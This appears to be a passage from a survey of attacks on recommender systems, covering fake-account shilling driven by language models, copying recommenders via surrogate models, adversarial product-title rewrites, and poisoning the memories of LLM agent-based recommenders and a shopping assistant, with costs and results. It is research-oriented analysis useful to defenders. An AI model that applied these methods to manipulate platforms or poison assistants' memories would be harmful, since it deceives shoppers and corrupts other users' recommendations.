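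An attacker can avoid most of the waiting by doing the reads before the injection, as in *AlignPoison*. These reads need no retraining between them, but they cannot show how the recommender will respond to the poison. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) names training time and restricted access as obstacles in real systems, and its attacker practises on a simulated recommender instead.

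### Fake customers run by language models

Newer attacks use language models to decide what fake users do. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent4SR, which uses GPT-4o-mini to simulate each fake user. The model first generates a profile of a person who would plausibly like the target product. Acting as that person, it looks through batches of items that the recommender displays and chooses some to rate and review. Its reviews of other products mention features that those products share with the target.

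Agent4SR reads recommendations to help each fake customer behave consistently. It receives no reward, and the attacker never checks whether the target item has moved up. Gu and colleagues argue that the regular feedback reinforcement learning needs is rarely available in practice.

The attack uses fewer rounds of feedback but needs many accounts. By default, the number of fake users is 5% of the number of real ones, which is 172 accounts in the book data, 135 for car products and 44 for pet supplies. On a platform with a million users, the same share would be 50,000 accounts, each with its own history and reviews.

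With Agent4SR, the average target book reached an HR@10 of 18.9% on NMF, a recommender that uses only ratings. An older attack with a fixed recipe did equally well. Agent4SR did clearly better on car products, at 6.2% against 3.2%, but the older attack did better on pet supplies, at 11.6% against 9.3%. On two recommenders that also use reviews, Agent4SR's hit ratios for books were only 1.1% and 0.6%, although these were still the highest or close to the highest among the attacks tested.

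The language model's general knowledge partly replaces the records from another platform that CopyAttack used. When Gu and colleagues gave the fake users random personalities instead of ones inferred from the target, the hit ratio on the first review-reading recommender fell from 1.12% to 0.78%. They suggest that the attack works best on books because the model has more knowledge of them.

*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, an attack in which one language-model agent uses feedback from the recommender to coordinate a group of fake users. Each fake user can explore, behave like an ordinary customer, promote the target or stay inactive. After each round, the agent checks how the target's average rank has changed on the fake users' lists and assigns new roles. The attack needs no training beforehand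 because the language model replaces a policy that would have to learn from rewards.

The coordinator also uses the early rounds to guess what kind of recommender it is attacking. If direct ratings of the target improve its rank, the coordinator assumes that the recommender learns a separate description of each item. If they don't, it assumes that the recommender uses a network, as PinSage does. The coordinator then looks for popular items that could connect the target to real users.

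With the same number of fake users and the same limit on their actions, AGAS did much better than PoisonRec. For unpopular films in a small MovieLens dataset, AGAS raised HR@10 on a standard recommender from 0.18% to 4.0%, while PoisonRec raised it to 1.3%. On Amazon data, AGAS raised it from 0.04% to 1.6%, and PoisonRec to 0.6%. In the ten tests on recommenders that learn separate item descriptions, AGAS's hit ratio was 2.4 to 2.9 times that of the best competing method. Nguyen and colleagues' reported percentage improvements do not quite match these hit ratios, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

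AGAS also depends on unusually detailed feedback. An item on 0.18% of top-10 lists is missing from almost every fake user's list, so the coordinator can follow its average rank only if the lists are far longer than ten items. If the rank doesn't move after individual ratings of the target, the coordinator takes this as one sign that the platform is suppressing the attack. But on a recommender that retrains once a day, the rank would not move until the next day, however effective the ratings were. The coordinator could mistake the delay for a defence and slow the attack.

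## Copying the recommender before attacking it

An attacker who waits for the platform to retrain after every batch of fake purchases may need months to learn which ones work. Model extraction moves most of this learning offline. The attacker collects recommendation lists from the victim and trains a surrogate model to produce similar ones, then designs the attack on the surrogate before using it on the real platform. In 2021, Yue and colleagues showed that this can work without any of the victim's training data against sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the order of the previous ones.

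### Training on the victim's own lists

The attacker needs browsing histories to send to the victim but has no real ones. Yue and colleagues build them from the victim's recommendations. The attacker starts a history with a random item, sends it to the victim, adds one of the recommended items and repeats. In the invented shop, a history with only a tent might return the sleeping bag and the stove. The attacker adds the stove, and the new history might return the headlamp and the sleeping bag. Because sequential recommenders learn to predict each next item in real histories, following their predictions produces fairly realistic histories.

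The surrogate trains on every list collected along the way. The victim returns no scores, so the surrogate has to learn from the order of the items. For a list of $k$ items, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$L = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\; s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\; n_i-s_i+\lambda_2)$$

Here $s_i$ is the surrogate's score for the item in position $i$ of the victim's list, and $n_i$ is the surrogate's score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. The first sum penalises the surrogate unless it scores each listed item at least $\lambda_1$ above the next one. The second penalises it unless it scores listed items at least $\lambda_2$ above random ones.

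Suppose the victim lists the stove first and the headlamp second, while an untrained surrogate gives the stove 0.5 and the headlamp 0.7. The random items are a novel at 0.6 and a mug at 0.1, and the margins are 0.1 and 0.2. Ranking the headlamp above the stove adds 0.3 to the loss. The novel also scores higher than the stove, which adds another 0.15, and the mug adds nothing. If training raises the stove to 0.9 and lowers the novel to 0.3, the loss falls to zero. The surrogate's scores need not equal the victim's, as long as they produce the same ranking.

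### How closely the surrogate matches

Yue and colleagues tested three sequential recommenders (NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec) on films from MovieLens, games from Steam and beauty products from Amazon. They trained surrogates on 5,000 generated histories and the top-100 lists the recommenders returned for them. On average, the surrogates kept about 94.5% of the original models' recall, which measures how often a user's real next item appeared in the top ten. The test was easy because the real item was ranked against only 100 random ones. Surrogates trained on completely random histories did about as well.

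Agreement, the share of the victim's top-k list that also appears in the surrogate's, is a better measure of a copy. It matters to an attacker because a surrogate can recommend well and still rank the target item quite differently from the victim. Average top-10 agreement was 0.574 with histories built from recommendations and 0.452 with random ones.

The copies' agreement with the original recommenders ranged from 0.747 for NARM on films to 0.291 for BERT4Rec on beauty products. The method of building histories did not always help. For NARM on beauty products, it gave an agreement of 0.425, while random histories gave 0.511.

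Yue and colleagues found that agreement rises quickly with the first queries and that later ones add little. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sim4Rec*, ran the same method with a budget of 1,000 histories, which gives a second point on the curve:

| Victim and data | Agreement, 1,000 histories | Agreement, 5,000 histories |
|---|---|---|
| NARM, films | 0.689 | 0.747 |
| SASRec, films | 0.502 | 0.662 |
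| NARM, games | 0.611 | 0.722 |
| SASRec, games | 0.502 | 0.702 |
| NARM, beauty | 0.364 | 0.425 |
| SASRec, beauty | 0.125 | 0.357 |

The average agreement is 0.47 with 1,000 histories and 0.60 with 5,000, so the first fifth of the budget produced more than three quarters of the agreement. For SASRec on beauty products, however, most of the agreement came after the first 1,000 histories. Each group trained its own victim models, so small differences between the columns mean little.

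A recommender for beauty products is hard to copy partly because the data are sparse, with 54,542 products and only about nine interactions per user. Yue and colleagues tested this by removing users and products with few records. When every remaining user and product had at least five interactions, the surrogate's agreement with the original recommender was between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the model. With at least eight, it was between 0.69 and 0.79. Filtering also shrinks the catalogue, leaving the surrogate fewer products to learn, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sparsity.

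An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design can choose a surrogate that copies well. NARM surrogates reached an average agreement of 0.597 across the victims, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec.

### Transferring the attack

Yue and colleagues used their surrogates to design two promotion attacks. The first is profile pollution. The attacker adds the target to a real user's history, then uses the surrogate's gradient to calculate how that entry's numerical representation should change to raise the target's score. The attacker finds the ten real items closest to the adjusted representation, tries each on the surrogate and keeps the best. Yue and colleagues added ten items to each film history and two to each of the others.

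The second attack injects fake accounts equal to 1% of the user base. Each fake history alternates between target items and items after which the surrogate gives the targets a low score. After retraining, the victim should recommend the targets even to people with unrelated interests. One batch of accounts promoted 25 targets at once, so the attacker had to wait for retraining only once.

The results use NDCG@10, a version of the hit ratio in which place $r$ counts for $1/\log_2(r+1)$, so first place is worth 1 and tenth place 0.29. This table averages the published figures over the three victims:

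| Target items | Before | Items added to real histories | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, most popular 20% | 0.207 | 0.979 | 0.256 |
| Films, middle 60% | 0.036 | 0.893 | 0.056 |
| Films, least popular 20% | 0.007 | 0.740 | 0.022 |
| Games, most popular 20% | 0.317 | 0.770 | 0.341 |
| Games, middle 60% | 0.011 | 0.359 | 0.020 |
| Games, least popular 20% | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| Beauty, most popular 20% | 0.256 | 0.665 | 0.422 |
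| Beauty, middle 60% | 0.027 | 0.256 | 0.220 |
| Beauty, least popular 20% | 0.004 | 0.189 | 0.119 |

These figures again come from rankings of only 101 items, and the averages combine very different results across victim models. For the least popular beauty products, adding items to histories raised the score to 0.557 on SASRec but to no more than 0.010 on the other two.

Fake accounts were surprisingly effective at promoting obscure beauty products, probably because those products have so little genuine data. The average product has about seven recorded interactions. Even if each of the 402 fake histories contained only ten items, five of them targets, each target would gain about 80 false interactions.

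It is unclear how accurate the surrogate has to be. For NARM, adding items chosen on the surrogate had 94.8% of the effect of adding items chosen on the victim itself for films, 66.2% for games and 55.6% for beauty products. With fake accounts, attacks built on the surrogate and on the victim had comparable results, and Yue and colleagues suggest that the method of generating the fake histories limited the attack. However, Wang and colleagues found that surrogates that agreed more closely with the victim produced stronger poisoning in both attacks they tried. Accuracy may matter only up to a point, since Wang and colleagues compared good copies with poor ones, while Yue and colleagues compared a fairly good copy with the original.

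### What 5,000 queries contain

Yue and colleagues count each generated history as one query, although the attacker reads a new list after every item. The histories were 200 items long for films and 50 for games and beauty products. The budget in reads is therefore roughly

$$5{,}000 \times 50 = 250{,}000 \quad \text{to} \quad 5{,}000 \times 200 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Yue and colleagues do not report these totals, which follow from the lengths they chose. In their released code, *RecSys-Model-Extraction-Attack*, the experimenter trains the victim locally before copying it, so reads are unrestricted and there is little reason to limit them.

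The experiments also assume an interface that accepts any history and returns a list without storing anything. On an ordinary shopping site, an attacker would have to create the histories by browsing, and the platform would record every click. The film data contain about a million interactions from 6,040 users. Copying the film recommender would add 5,000 invented users and another million interactions. If the platform retrained on them, the recommender would change substantially while the attacker was still copying it. The problem is smaller for games, where 250,000 false interactions would be added to 3.7 million real ones.

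On the other hand, copying needs no edits to a live listing and no waits for retraining between reads.

### When a copy pays for itself

A direct attack has to start again for each product, whereas an attacker can use the same surrogate for many. If copying the recommender costs $B$ queries, and a direct attack costs $q$ queries per item, the copy is cheaper for $m$ items when

$$B < qm, \quad \text{or} \quad m > \frac{B}{q}$$

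The number of items needed for a copy to break even depends heavily on whether we count published queries or reads. In published queries, a copy that takes 5,000 breaks even with DeepWordBug, the typo attack on titles, after $5{,}000/38.6$, or about 130 items. In reads, it breaks even by the second item if it takes 250,000 reads and by the eighth if it takes a million.

Attacks that read fewer lists are much harder to beat:

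| Direct attack | Reads per item | Break-even, copy costs 250,000 reads | Break-even, copy costs 1,000,000 reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, sports titles | about 137,000 | 1.8 items | 7.3 items |
| Photo attack on all customers | 5,280 | 47 items | 189 items |
| KGAttack, fake purchases | 1,250 | 200 items | 800 items |

These attacks had different victims and achieved different amounts of promotion, so the table gives only a sense of scale. A surrogate that represents products only by their ID codes cannot be used to test titles or photos, so to replace DeepWordBug, an attacker would need a surrogate that takes text as input.

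The formula assumes that using the copy requires no reads from the real platform. If the attacker uses $c$ reads per item to check that the attack has worked there, the break-even point becomes $B/(q-c)$. With 50 such reads per item, the figure for KGAttack rises only from 200 to 208. Ageing of the copy is a bigger problem, because if the recommender changes enough to require a new copy every month, only the items promoted in that month count towards $m$.

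Someone selling a single lamp would rarely have 200 items to promote, but a business that promotes products for many sellers might. The alleged fake-review provider in Singapore had about 100 clients, each of whom may have had several products.

Copying the recommender first can save time even when the attacker is promoting only one item. On a platform that retrains weekly, KGAttack would take 25 weeks. Making a copy from 250,000 reads, at four reads a minute, would take about six weeks. Injecting the fake accounts and waiting for one retraining would add another week.

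### Copying from public item pages

Some sites show every visitor the same recommendations. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses lists of this kind, such as Amazon's "Customers who viewed this item also viewed". The attacker opens a random product's page, records the related items, moves to one of them and repeats, with higher-ranked items more likely to be chosen. This requires no fake purchases. On sites such as MovieLens, where the list depends on the user's own ratings, the attacker has to create fake accounts and rate random items.

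The surrogate in *Reverse Attack* gives each item a position described by 128 numbers, with related items close together. To promote a target, the attacker calculates how these positions would have to shift to bring the target closer to many other items. The attacker then works out which pairs of items customers would have to view or buy together more often to cause that shift. Each fake customer's history contains ten of these pairs and 30 popular items as filler.

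The researchers collected lists from live sites at no more than four requests a minute without being blocked. Their surrogate reproduced 73.8% of the top-10 recommendations for items from across Amazon, 80.1% for Amazon books and 97.4% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan. They chose the test items from the data they had collected, so many of the correct answers were probably already in the data used to build the surrogate. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the surrogate could predict lists for new items.

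A broader test on MovieLens data compared the surrogate's similarity scores for pairs of items with the victim's. Across five recommenders and both data-collection methods, the correlation was between 0.48 and 0.68. This suggests the surrogate learned the general structure of the catalogue but missed a lot of detail.

For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the attack itself only on stored datasets. Against an item-based recommender for Amazon books, fake accounts equal to 0.1% of the user base gave the target books 6.2% of the places in top-10 lists. With 5% fake accounts, the share rose to 39.8%, compared with 3.5% for a fixed attack that used random filler items.

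*Reverse Attack* argues that real attackers would concentrate on one small category. In a test on blues music, with 3,205 items and 6,772 users, 100 fake accounts gave the targets 42.9% of top-10 places. But the attacker first collected 100,000 series of recommendations to copy the recommender. If the site personalised its lists, so that each series needed its own account, copying would take 100,000 accounts, a thousand times as many as the attack itself.

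### Spending fewer queries

Later work has tried to reduce queries by giving the attacker some real data. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, call it unreasonable to assume that an attacker can make as many queries as the 2021 method needs. Their attacker has 10% of the victim's training data, possibly from a public release or stolen accounts, and may also have data from a competitor that sells the same items. The surrogate combines what it learns about each item from both sources, then trains further on the victim's recommendation lists for the users in the 10% sample.

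This needs one recommendation list per known user. On a platform with 6,040 users, a sample of a tenth of them would take about 600 reads instead of hundreds of thousands. However, the attacker must see what those users are recommended, which normally requires access to their accounts.

*Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) also gives the attacker up to 10% of the real data, but only to guide how the fake histories develop. Real users sometimes follow recommendations and sometimes look for something else. To imitate this, the attacker trains one model to select items from the victim's list as a real user would, and another to determine when to ignore the list and pick from the whole catalogue.

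Zhang and Liu count one generated history as one query, which may leave out many earlier reads of the victim's recommendations. To learn when real users follow recommendations, the attacker must compare each item in those users' histories with the list the victim would have shown just before it. A 10% sample of a dataset with a million interactions would require about 100,000 reads before the attacker generated any histories.

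Other researchers have improved the copies without using real data. Wang and colleagues noticed that histories built by following recommendations contain too many popular items and repeats. *Sim4Rec* makes an item less likely to be chosen the more often it has already appeared, and halves its chance if it is already in the current history. A generator trained on these histories then looks for new ones on which the surrogate and the victim give different recommendations, so the attacker uses more queries where the surrogate can still improve.

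With 1,000 histories, *Sim4Rec* reached an average agreement of 0.56 across the six combinations of model and data in the earlier table. The 2021 method reached 0.47 with the same budget and 0.60 with five times the budget. In one test on beauty products, *Sim4Rec* needed 2,000 histories to match what the older method achieved with 5,000. The better starting histories mattered more than the search for disagreements, since removing them lowered agreement by 0.147 on average, while removing the search lowered it by 0.065. *Sim4Rec* still requires many reads, between 50,000 and 200,000 for 1,000 histories of 50 to 200 items.

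*LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses language-model agents to generate the histories. The surrogate's design can matter too. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (2025) uses a surrogate that learns from a network of users and items. Without any real data, it copied one recommender 17.4% better than Zhu and colleagues' method, which had both real data and queries.

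An attacker can also get more out of each list. The 2021 loss treats a mistake between first and second place the same as one between 99th and 100th. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, keep that loss but add a second one that gives higher places more weight. They assign place $j$ the value $v(j) = \alpha^{j-1}$ and turn these values into a probability distribution:

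$$p(j) = \frac{\exp(v(j)/\tau)}{\sum_{t=1}^{k}\exp(v(t)/\tau)}$$

The surrogate learns to give the listed items similar probabilities. With the published settings, $\alpha = 0.97$ and $\tau = 0.5$, first place counts about 6% more than second and nearly seven times as much as 100th. The method therefore emphasises the upper part of the list without concentrating on the first few places.

Across nine combinations of model and data, average agreement rose from 0.574 with the 2021 method to 0.627 with the newer one. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues do not state a query budget, and several of their results for the older method are identical to those published in 2021, even though they trained new victim models. In one case, three of the four figures match the original, but agreement is 0.607 instead of 0.667, which looks like a copying error. Correcting it would reduce the average improvement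 from 0.053 to about 0.046.

### Recommenders with a hidden prompt

An LLM-based recommender is harder to copy because its answers also depend on the platform's prompt, which outsiders cannot see. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* introduces PUDA, an attack designed to infer this prompt and train a surrogate to use with it.

The attacker starts with 20% of the platform's interactions, which might come from public reviews. The attacker shows a language model, GPT-4o, examples of users' histories and the items they chose next, and it generates prompts that could have produced those choices. The attacker tries each prompt on the surrogate and scores how well the surrogate predicts the real next items. GPT-4o then combines the two best prompts and rewrites some of the others. The attacker repeats the process until the top score stops rising.

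This search makes no queries to the victim, however many prompts it tries. But it selects prompts that help the surrogate predict what users did, whether or not the victim would have recommended the same items. If the platform's prompt instructed the model to favour new products, for instance, nothing in the search would directly steer it towards that instruction.

The attacker uses the queries to train the surrogate. It alters known histories by swapping items, deleting items or taking only part of a history, then asks the victim for one recommendation per altered version. The PUDA paper limits the attacker to a small number of queries but doesn't give the number. Altering one history for each user in a 20% sample of the beauty data would take about 8,000 queries.

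PUDA then changes the target's title and the platform's behavioural data. The language model rewrites the title to resemble those of popular items and items the surrogate often recommends. For example, "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" becomes "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". Fake accounts equal to 2% of the user base buy the target alongside items the surrogate suggests and other popular products. The attacker checks the whole plan on the surrogate first, so the real attack needs only one edit per target and one retraining.

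On beauty products, PUDA used about 800 fake accounts to raise the average HR@10 of five very unpopular targets from 0.0105% to 0.0405%. This is nearly a fourfold increase, but among 40,226 users, the average target went from appearing in about four top-10 lists to about 16. The average HR@10 for a product in a catalogue of that size is 0.018%, so PUDA moved the targets from below average to about twice the average.

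The gains on the other datasets were also small. On Goodreads, the targets never reached a top-10 list, and the number of top-50 lists the average target appeared in rose from zero to about four. On Steam, that number rose from about 25 to 49. The surrogate was a smaller version of the victim's language model, which may have made the attack transfer more easily than it would to an unknown model.

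Attacks that didn't copy the recommender achieved much of the same gain on beauty products. DeepWordBug's typos, combined with fake accounts that bought random items, put the average target on about 13 top-10 lists, three or four fewer than PUDA. On Goodreads, inserting punctuation into the titles, without any fake accounts, produced the same top-50 hit ratio as PUDA.

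## Attacks that need few or no queries

A query limit cannot stop an attack that never queries the recommender. The seller of the reading lamp could ask a chatbot for a more appealing title and publish it without ever looking at a recommendation list. If attacks like this work well, a platform needs another defence against them.

### Rewriting without feedback

Zhang and colleagues tried two such attacks on their Amazon data. In one, GPT-3.5 rewrote each title to make it more attractive to customers. In the other, they added a few random words such as "great", "perfect" or "bought" to the end of the title. The table shows the change in average exposure on RecFormer for both attacks and, for comparison, for the typo attack DeepWordBug, which used 33 to 49 queries per item.

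| Version of RecFormer | Attack | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Chatbot rewrite | +3.9% | +27.2% | +24.7% |
| Pre-trained | Positive words | −14.4% | −15.2% | 0.0% |
| Pre-trained | DeepWordBug | +427% | +365% | +264% |
| Fine-tuned | Chatbot rewrite | +0.8% | −17.7% | −8.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Positive words | −16.1% | −9.7% | −5.1% |
| Fine-tuned | DeepWordBug | +220% | +212% | +196% |

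At best, the rewrite raised the average beauty product's appearances from about 102 users' top-50 lists to about 130, out of 22,363 users. On the fine-tuned model, which is closer to what a shop would run, it had almost no effect or reduced exposure. The chatbot's wording was meant to appeal to shoppers, but RecFormer compares a title with the titles in each user's history, and "perfect" probably matches few of those.

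Some items did much better than the average. The chatbot turned "Fisher-Price Fun-2-Learn Smart Tablet" into "Interactive Learning Tablet for Kids", which raised its exposure from 0.76% to 3.35%. DeepWordBug's misspelling of the same title also reached 3.35%. But the chatbot's rewrite dropped the brand name, and many other rewrites failed, so a seller who never checks the recommendation lists cannot tell whether a new title worked.

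Results elsewhere depend on the task. On P5 and TALLRec, chatbot rewrites changed the average predicted probability by between −4.0% and +7.9%. *SEEM* (2025), which studies how language models choose software tools, found that rewriting a tool's description with ChatGPT barely changed the results. Rewriting worked much better in Nimase and colleagues' tests on short product lists, where it moved 22% of targets into first place. When a language model compares ten descriptions, its choice may depend on the same things as a shopper's.

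### Fixed recipes for fake accounts

The oldest shilling attacks also need no feedback. In a random attack, each fake account rates the target highly and fills the rest of its profile with random items. A bandwagon attack uses popular items instead, so the fake profiles overlap with those of many real users.

These recipes barely affected RecFormer. On toys, 1,000 bandwagon accounts, about 5% of the user base, raised the targets' exposure only from 0.422% to 0.481%. They also lowered the recommender's accuracy by about 7%, which a platform might notice.

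On TALLRec the effects were larger but unpredictable. Random profiles raised the average prediction for target beauty products from 5.7% to 8.5%, but lowered it for toys from 55.5% to 36.5%. Bandwagon profiles lowered the beauty average to 0.8%. A seller who used either kind of profile without checking its effect could easily have demoted the product.

Fixed recipes work better on recommenders that learn mainly from behaviour. In Chen and colleagues' tests of KGAttack, obscure films appeared in no top-20 lists before the attack and in 46.4% of them after profiles with random filler were added, although each list was drawn from only 101 films. An attacker can also optimise fake profiles on one such recommender and use them on another. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2020) found that these profiles still promoted the target items, but were less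 effective for unpopular ones.

### Transfer between models

Transfer lets a seller run a full search without querying the platform. The seller searches for a product title using a model they control, then publishes the best one. This model can be one that anyone can download, rather than a surrogate trained on the platform's outputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer among three recommenders. They ran TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones, on one recommender and tried the resulting item titles on the other two. TALLRec and CoLLM are built on the language model LLaMA, and RecFormer is built on Longformer. The table shows the change in exposure for RecFormer and in predicted probability for TALLRec and CoLLM.

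| Titles designed on | Titles tested on | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLLM | TALLRec | +17% | +33% | +7% |
| TALLRec | CoLLM | +6% | +26% | +10% |
| RecFormer | TALLRec | −17% | −7% | −3% |
| RecFormer | CoLLM | −1% | −5% | −7% |
| TALLRec | RecFormer | −57% | −72% | −38% |
| CoLLM | RecFormer | −48% | −56% | −54% |

Attack titles written for either of the two LLaMA recommenders also worked on the other, but they hurt promotion in all twelve cases where the base models differed. The successful transfers gained only about a fifth to a half as many percentage points as TextFooler did when it queried the same recommender directly, though this comparison is rough because the starting levels differ.

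Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer only between recommenders with the same base model. Three recommenders are too few to establish this, especially since TALLRec and CoLLM share more than their base model, LLaMA. Both prompt it with almost the same yes/no question about whether a user would enjoy a product, whereas RecFormer does not use a question.

Other experiments have found that attack texts transfer between base models. In *SEEM*, texts designed on GPT-3.5 also worked on Llama and Vicuna, but texts designed on those smaller models had little effect on GPT-3.5. *DrunkAgent* (2025) attacks recommenders in which language-model agents keep a memory of each user, and reports that its texts work regardless of the victim's architecture, parameters and prompts.

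*Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later tested DrunkAgent on three agent-based recommenders, with mixed results. For CDs, the target item appeared in 38% of top-20 lists on one recommender, but in only 1% and 3% on the other two. For musical instruments, it appeared in 56% to 59% of lists on all three. Only some malicious item texts transfer, and only to some models, although *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes them as transferable across models and tasks.

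If many shops build their recommenders on a few base models, an attacker could use their own copy of one to design a product title that works in several shops. The attacker can query that copy as often as they like, and no shop sees the queries. Each shop's fine-tuning and prompt would weaken the effect, and the attacker still has to guess the base model. For sports goods on TALLRec, a title designed on the other LLaMA recommender gained 17%, and one designed on RecFormer lost 17%. With equal gains and losses, an attacker who never checks the result gains on average only if the guess is right more than half the time.

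### Photos in an assistant's memory

*Visual Inception* reports that transfer did better than thousands of queries in an attack on a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant stores users' photos and retrieves up to five of them when they seem relevant to a request. The attacker slightly alters a photo, say of a living room, so that an image network represents it as something close to "Brand X furniture". When the user later asks for a desk, the assistant retrieves the photo and favours Brand X.

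The main measure is the share of sessions in which the assistant recommends what the attacker wanted and checks trace the recommendation to the altered photo. One check is to remove the photo from memory and see whether the recommendation changes. This success rate is not comparable to exposure, because the photo must already be in the user's memory. The attacker might get it there through a photo-sharing site, but the success rate does not account for how hard that is.

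To attack without queries, the attacker designs the alteration on a group of public image networks. The table compares this with attacks that make queries.

| Attack | Queries | Success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from several networks | 0 | 71.3% | 2 minutes |
| Similarity score visible | 1,000 | 58.3% | 45 minutes |
| Similarity score visible | 5,000 | 64.7% | 3.6 hours |
| Only retrieval visible | 1,000 | 42.1% | 52 minutes |
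| Only retrieval visible | 10,000 | 51.8% | 8.1 hours |

Queries may still be useful despite these results. The transfer attack could calculate exact gradients on its own networks, while the other attacks had to estimate them from the victim's responses. Combining surrogate models with queries might work better than using either alone. In Suya and colleagues' work on image classifiers, surrogate models greatly reduced the number of queries an older attack needed.

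It is also unclear how hard the transfer test was, because *Visual Inception* calls it a separate protocol and does not specify whether the victim's image network was among those the attacker used. In another test, where the attacker did use the victim's network, the same kind of attack succeeded 76% to 79% of the time. Transfer from one network to a different one succeeded 68.8% of the time on average. The 71.3% result lies between these figures, so it could reflect either situation.

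The attacker also has to predict what users will ask. The attack's main reported success rate, 82.3%, applies when these predictions match the real requests completely. With a 30% overlap, the rate fell to 61.2%.

As with titles, the attack transferred better between similar models. Its success rate was about 30 percentage points lower against DINOv2, an image network trained without text, than against networks trained to match pictures with captions. Changing the assistant's language model had much less effect, with success rates between 74% and 82% on four models.

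### Planning from best-seller lists

The recommenders that Hao and colleagues attack keep a plain-language memory for each user and product. After a user interacts with a product, a language model rewrites both memories to reflect the interaction. A claim can therefore pass from a product to a user, and from that user to other products.

Hao and colleagues measured this by planting four unusual phrases in the memory of one invented user and removing that user after one round. By the fifth round, at least one of the phrases had appeared in the memories of 38% of the 100 real users, compared with 2% when nothing was planted. An outsider could not write into a memory this way, so their attack, VirusCascade, edits the target's description and controls a few fake accounts. The recommender then spreads the effect.

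The attacker plans the attack using only public information. A language model reads the descriptions of ten popular products and summarises why people buy them. If the invented shop's best-sellers are tents and sleeping bags, the reasons might include being light and easy to pack. The model then rewrites the reading lamp's description to include the reasons that could plausibly apply to it.

Each fake account follows a path of purchases from a popular product to the target. The attacker gives every possible step from one product to another a cost and looks for the cheapest path:

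$$\text{cost} = 0.9\,d + 0.1\,b$$

Here $d$ is the difference in meaning between the two products' public texts, and $b$ is a language model's estimate of how odd the step would look. With these default weights, $d$ counts most. If the direct step from the tent to the lamp scores 0.7, but the two steps through the headlamp score 0.3 and 0.2, the fake customer follows the route with the lower total and buys the headlamp in between.

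In the main experiments, the attacker had five fake accounts among 100 real users, with at most six interactions each. The whole attack was one edit and no more than 30 false interactions, and it needed no feedback from the recommender. The table averages the results over three agent-based recommenders:

| Target's category | In top 10 | In top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CDs | 14% | 46% |
| Films and TV | 9% | 31% |
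| Car products | 14% | 39% |
| Musical instruments | 54% | 81% |
| Item in a random position | 10% | 20% |

The last row matters because each list ranked only 100 candidates. In every category except musical instruments, the attack moved the target to a fairly good position in the top 20 but did little better than chance at reaching the top 10. Hao and colleagues do not report the target's exposure before the attack. That exposure was probably low for CDs, where most rival attacks left the target on almost no top-10 lists. Nearly all the published rates correspond to whole numbers of users out of 99 or 100, which suggests that each category had only one target.

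The new description and the planned purchases were much more effective together. On CDs and films, the full attack put the promoted item in an average of 38% of top-20 lists. That fell to 14% with the original description and to 12% with random purchases instead of the planned ones.

The budget is small partly because the platform is small. When Hao and colleagues kept five fake accounts but increased the real users to 500, the average for CDs fell from 46% to 12%, below the average for an item in a random position. An attacker would need many more accounts on a large platform, and the experiments do not show whether the same proportion of fake accounts would be enough.

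The language model used to write the description also made a big difference. Averaged over CDs and films, descriptions written by GPT-4o got the promoted item into 38% of top-20 lists, compared with 27% for Gemini 2.5 and 16% for LLaMA-3. Hao and colleagues argue that the attack does not depend on matching the victim's model, but the recommenders ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is closely related to GPT-4o. These results don't show whether GPT-4o did best because of that similarity or because it writes better descriptions.

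### Fake visits on real services

Lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" are easier to attack because anyone can read them. They are based on co-visits, which occur when someone views two items in the same session. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai worked out how many fake co-visits it takes to get an item onto such a list.

In a version that YouTube had described, the similarity of two items is the number of co-visits divided by the product of their total views. Suppose the lamp has 100 views, none in the same session as the tent. The last product on the tent's list has 400 views, 80 of them with the tent. The tent's own views affect both similarities equally, so they cancel out. To take that product's place, the seller needs $m$ fake co-visits such that

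$$\frac{m}{100+m} > \frac{80}{400}$$

An item with fewer views needs fewer fake co-visits, although the recommender may exclude items below some minimum number of views. An attacker with a limited number of fake co-visits chooses the set of pages that gives the target the largest total audience.

An outsider cannot see how often people view two items together, so the attacker estimates an upper limit for this count, adds co-visits gradually and stops when the target appears on the recommendation list. The attacker gets this feedback from public pages. In a simulation with 100,000 items, an attacker who could see only the lists achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew all the counts.

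Yang and colleagues spent about a week estimating what they couldn't see, then tried the attack on five real services for three weeks. They chose 40 items on each service and tried to promote half of them and demote the rest.

| Service | Fake co-visits per 12 hours | Three-week total | Result for the average promoted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 2,400 | about 101,000 | On the lists of more than 200 videos |
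| eBay | 2,400 | about 101,000 | Fewer lists than on YouTube |
| Amazon | 3,000 | 126,000 | On some products' lists |
| Yelp | 3,000 | 126,000 | On the lists of more than 20 restaurants |
| LinkedIn | Not given | Not given | On about 15 more lists |

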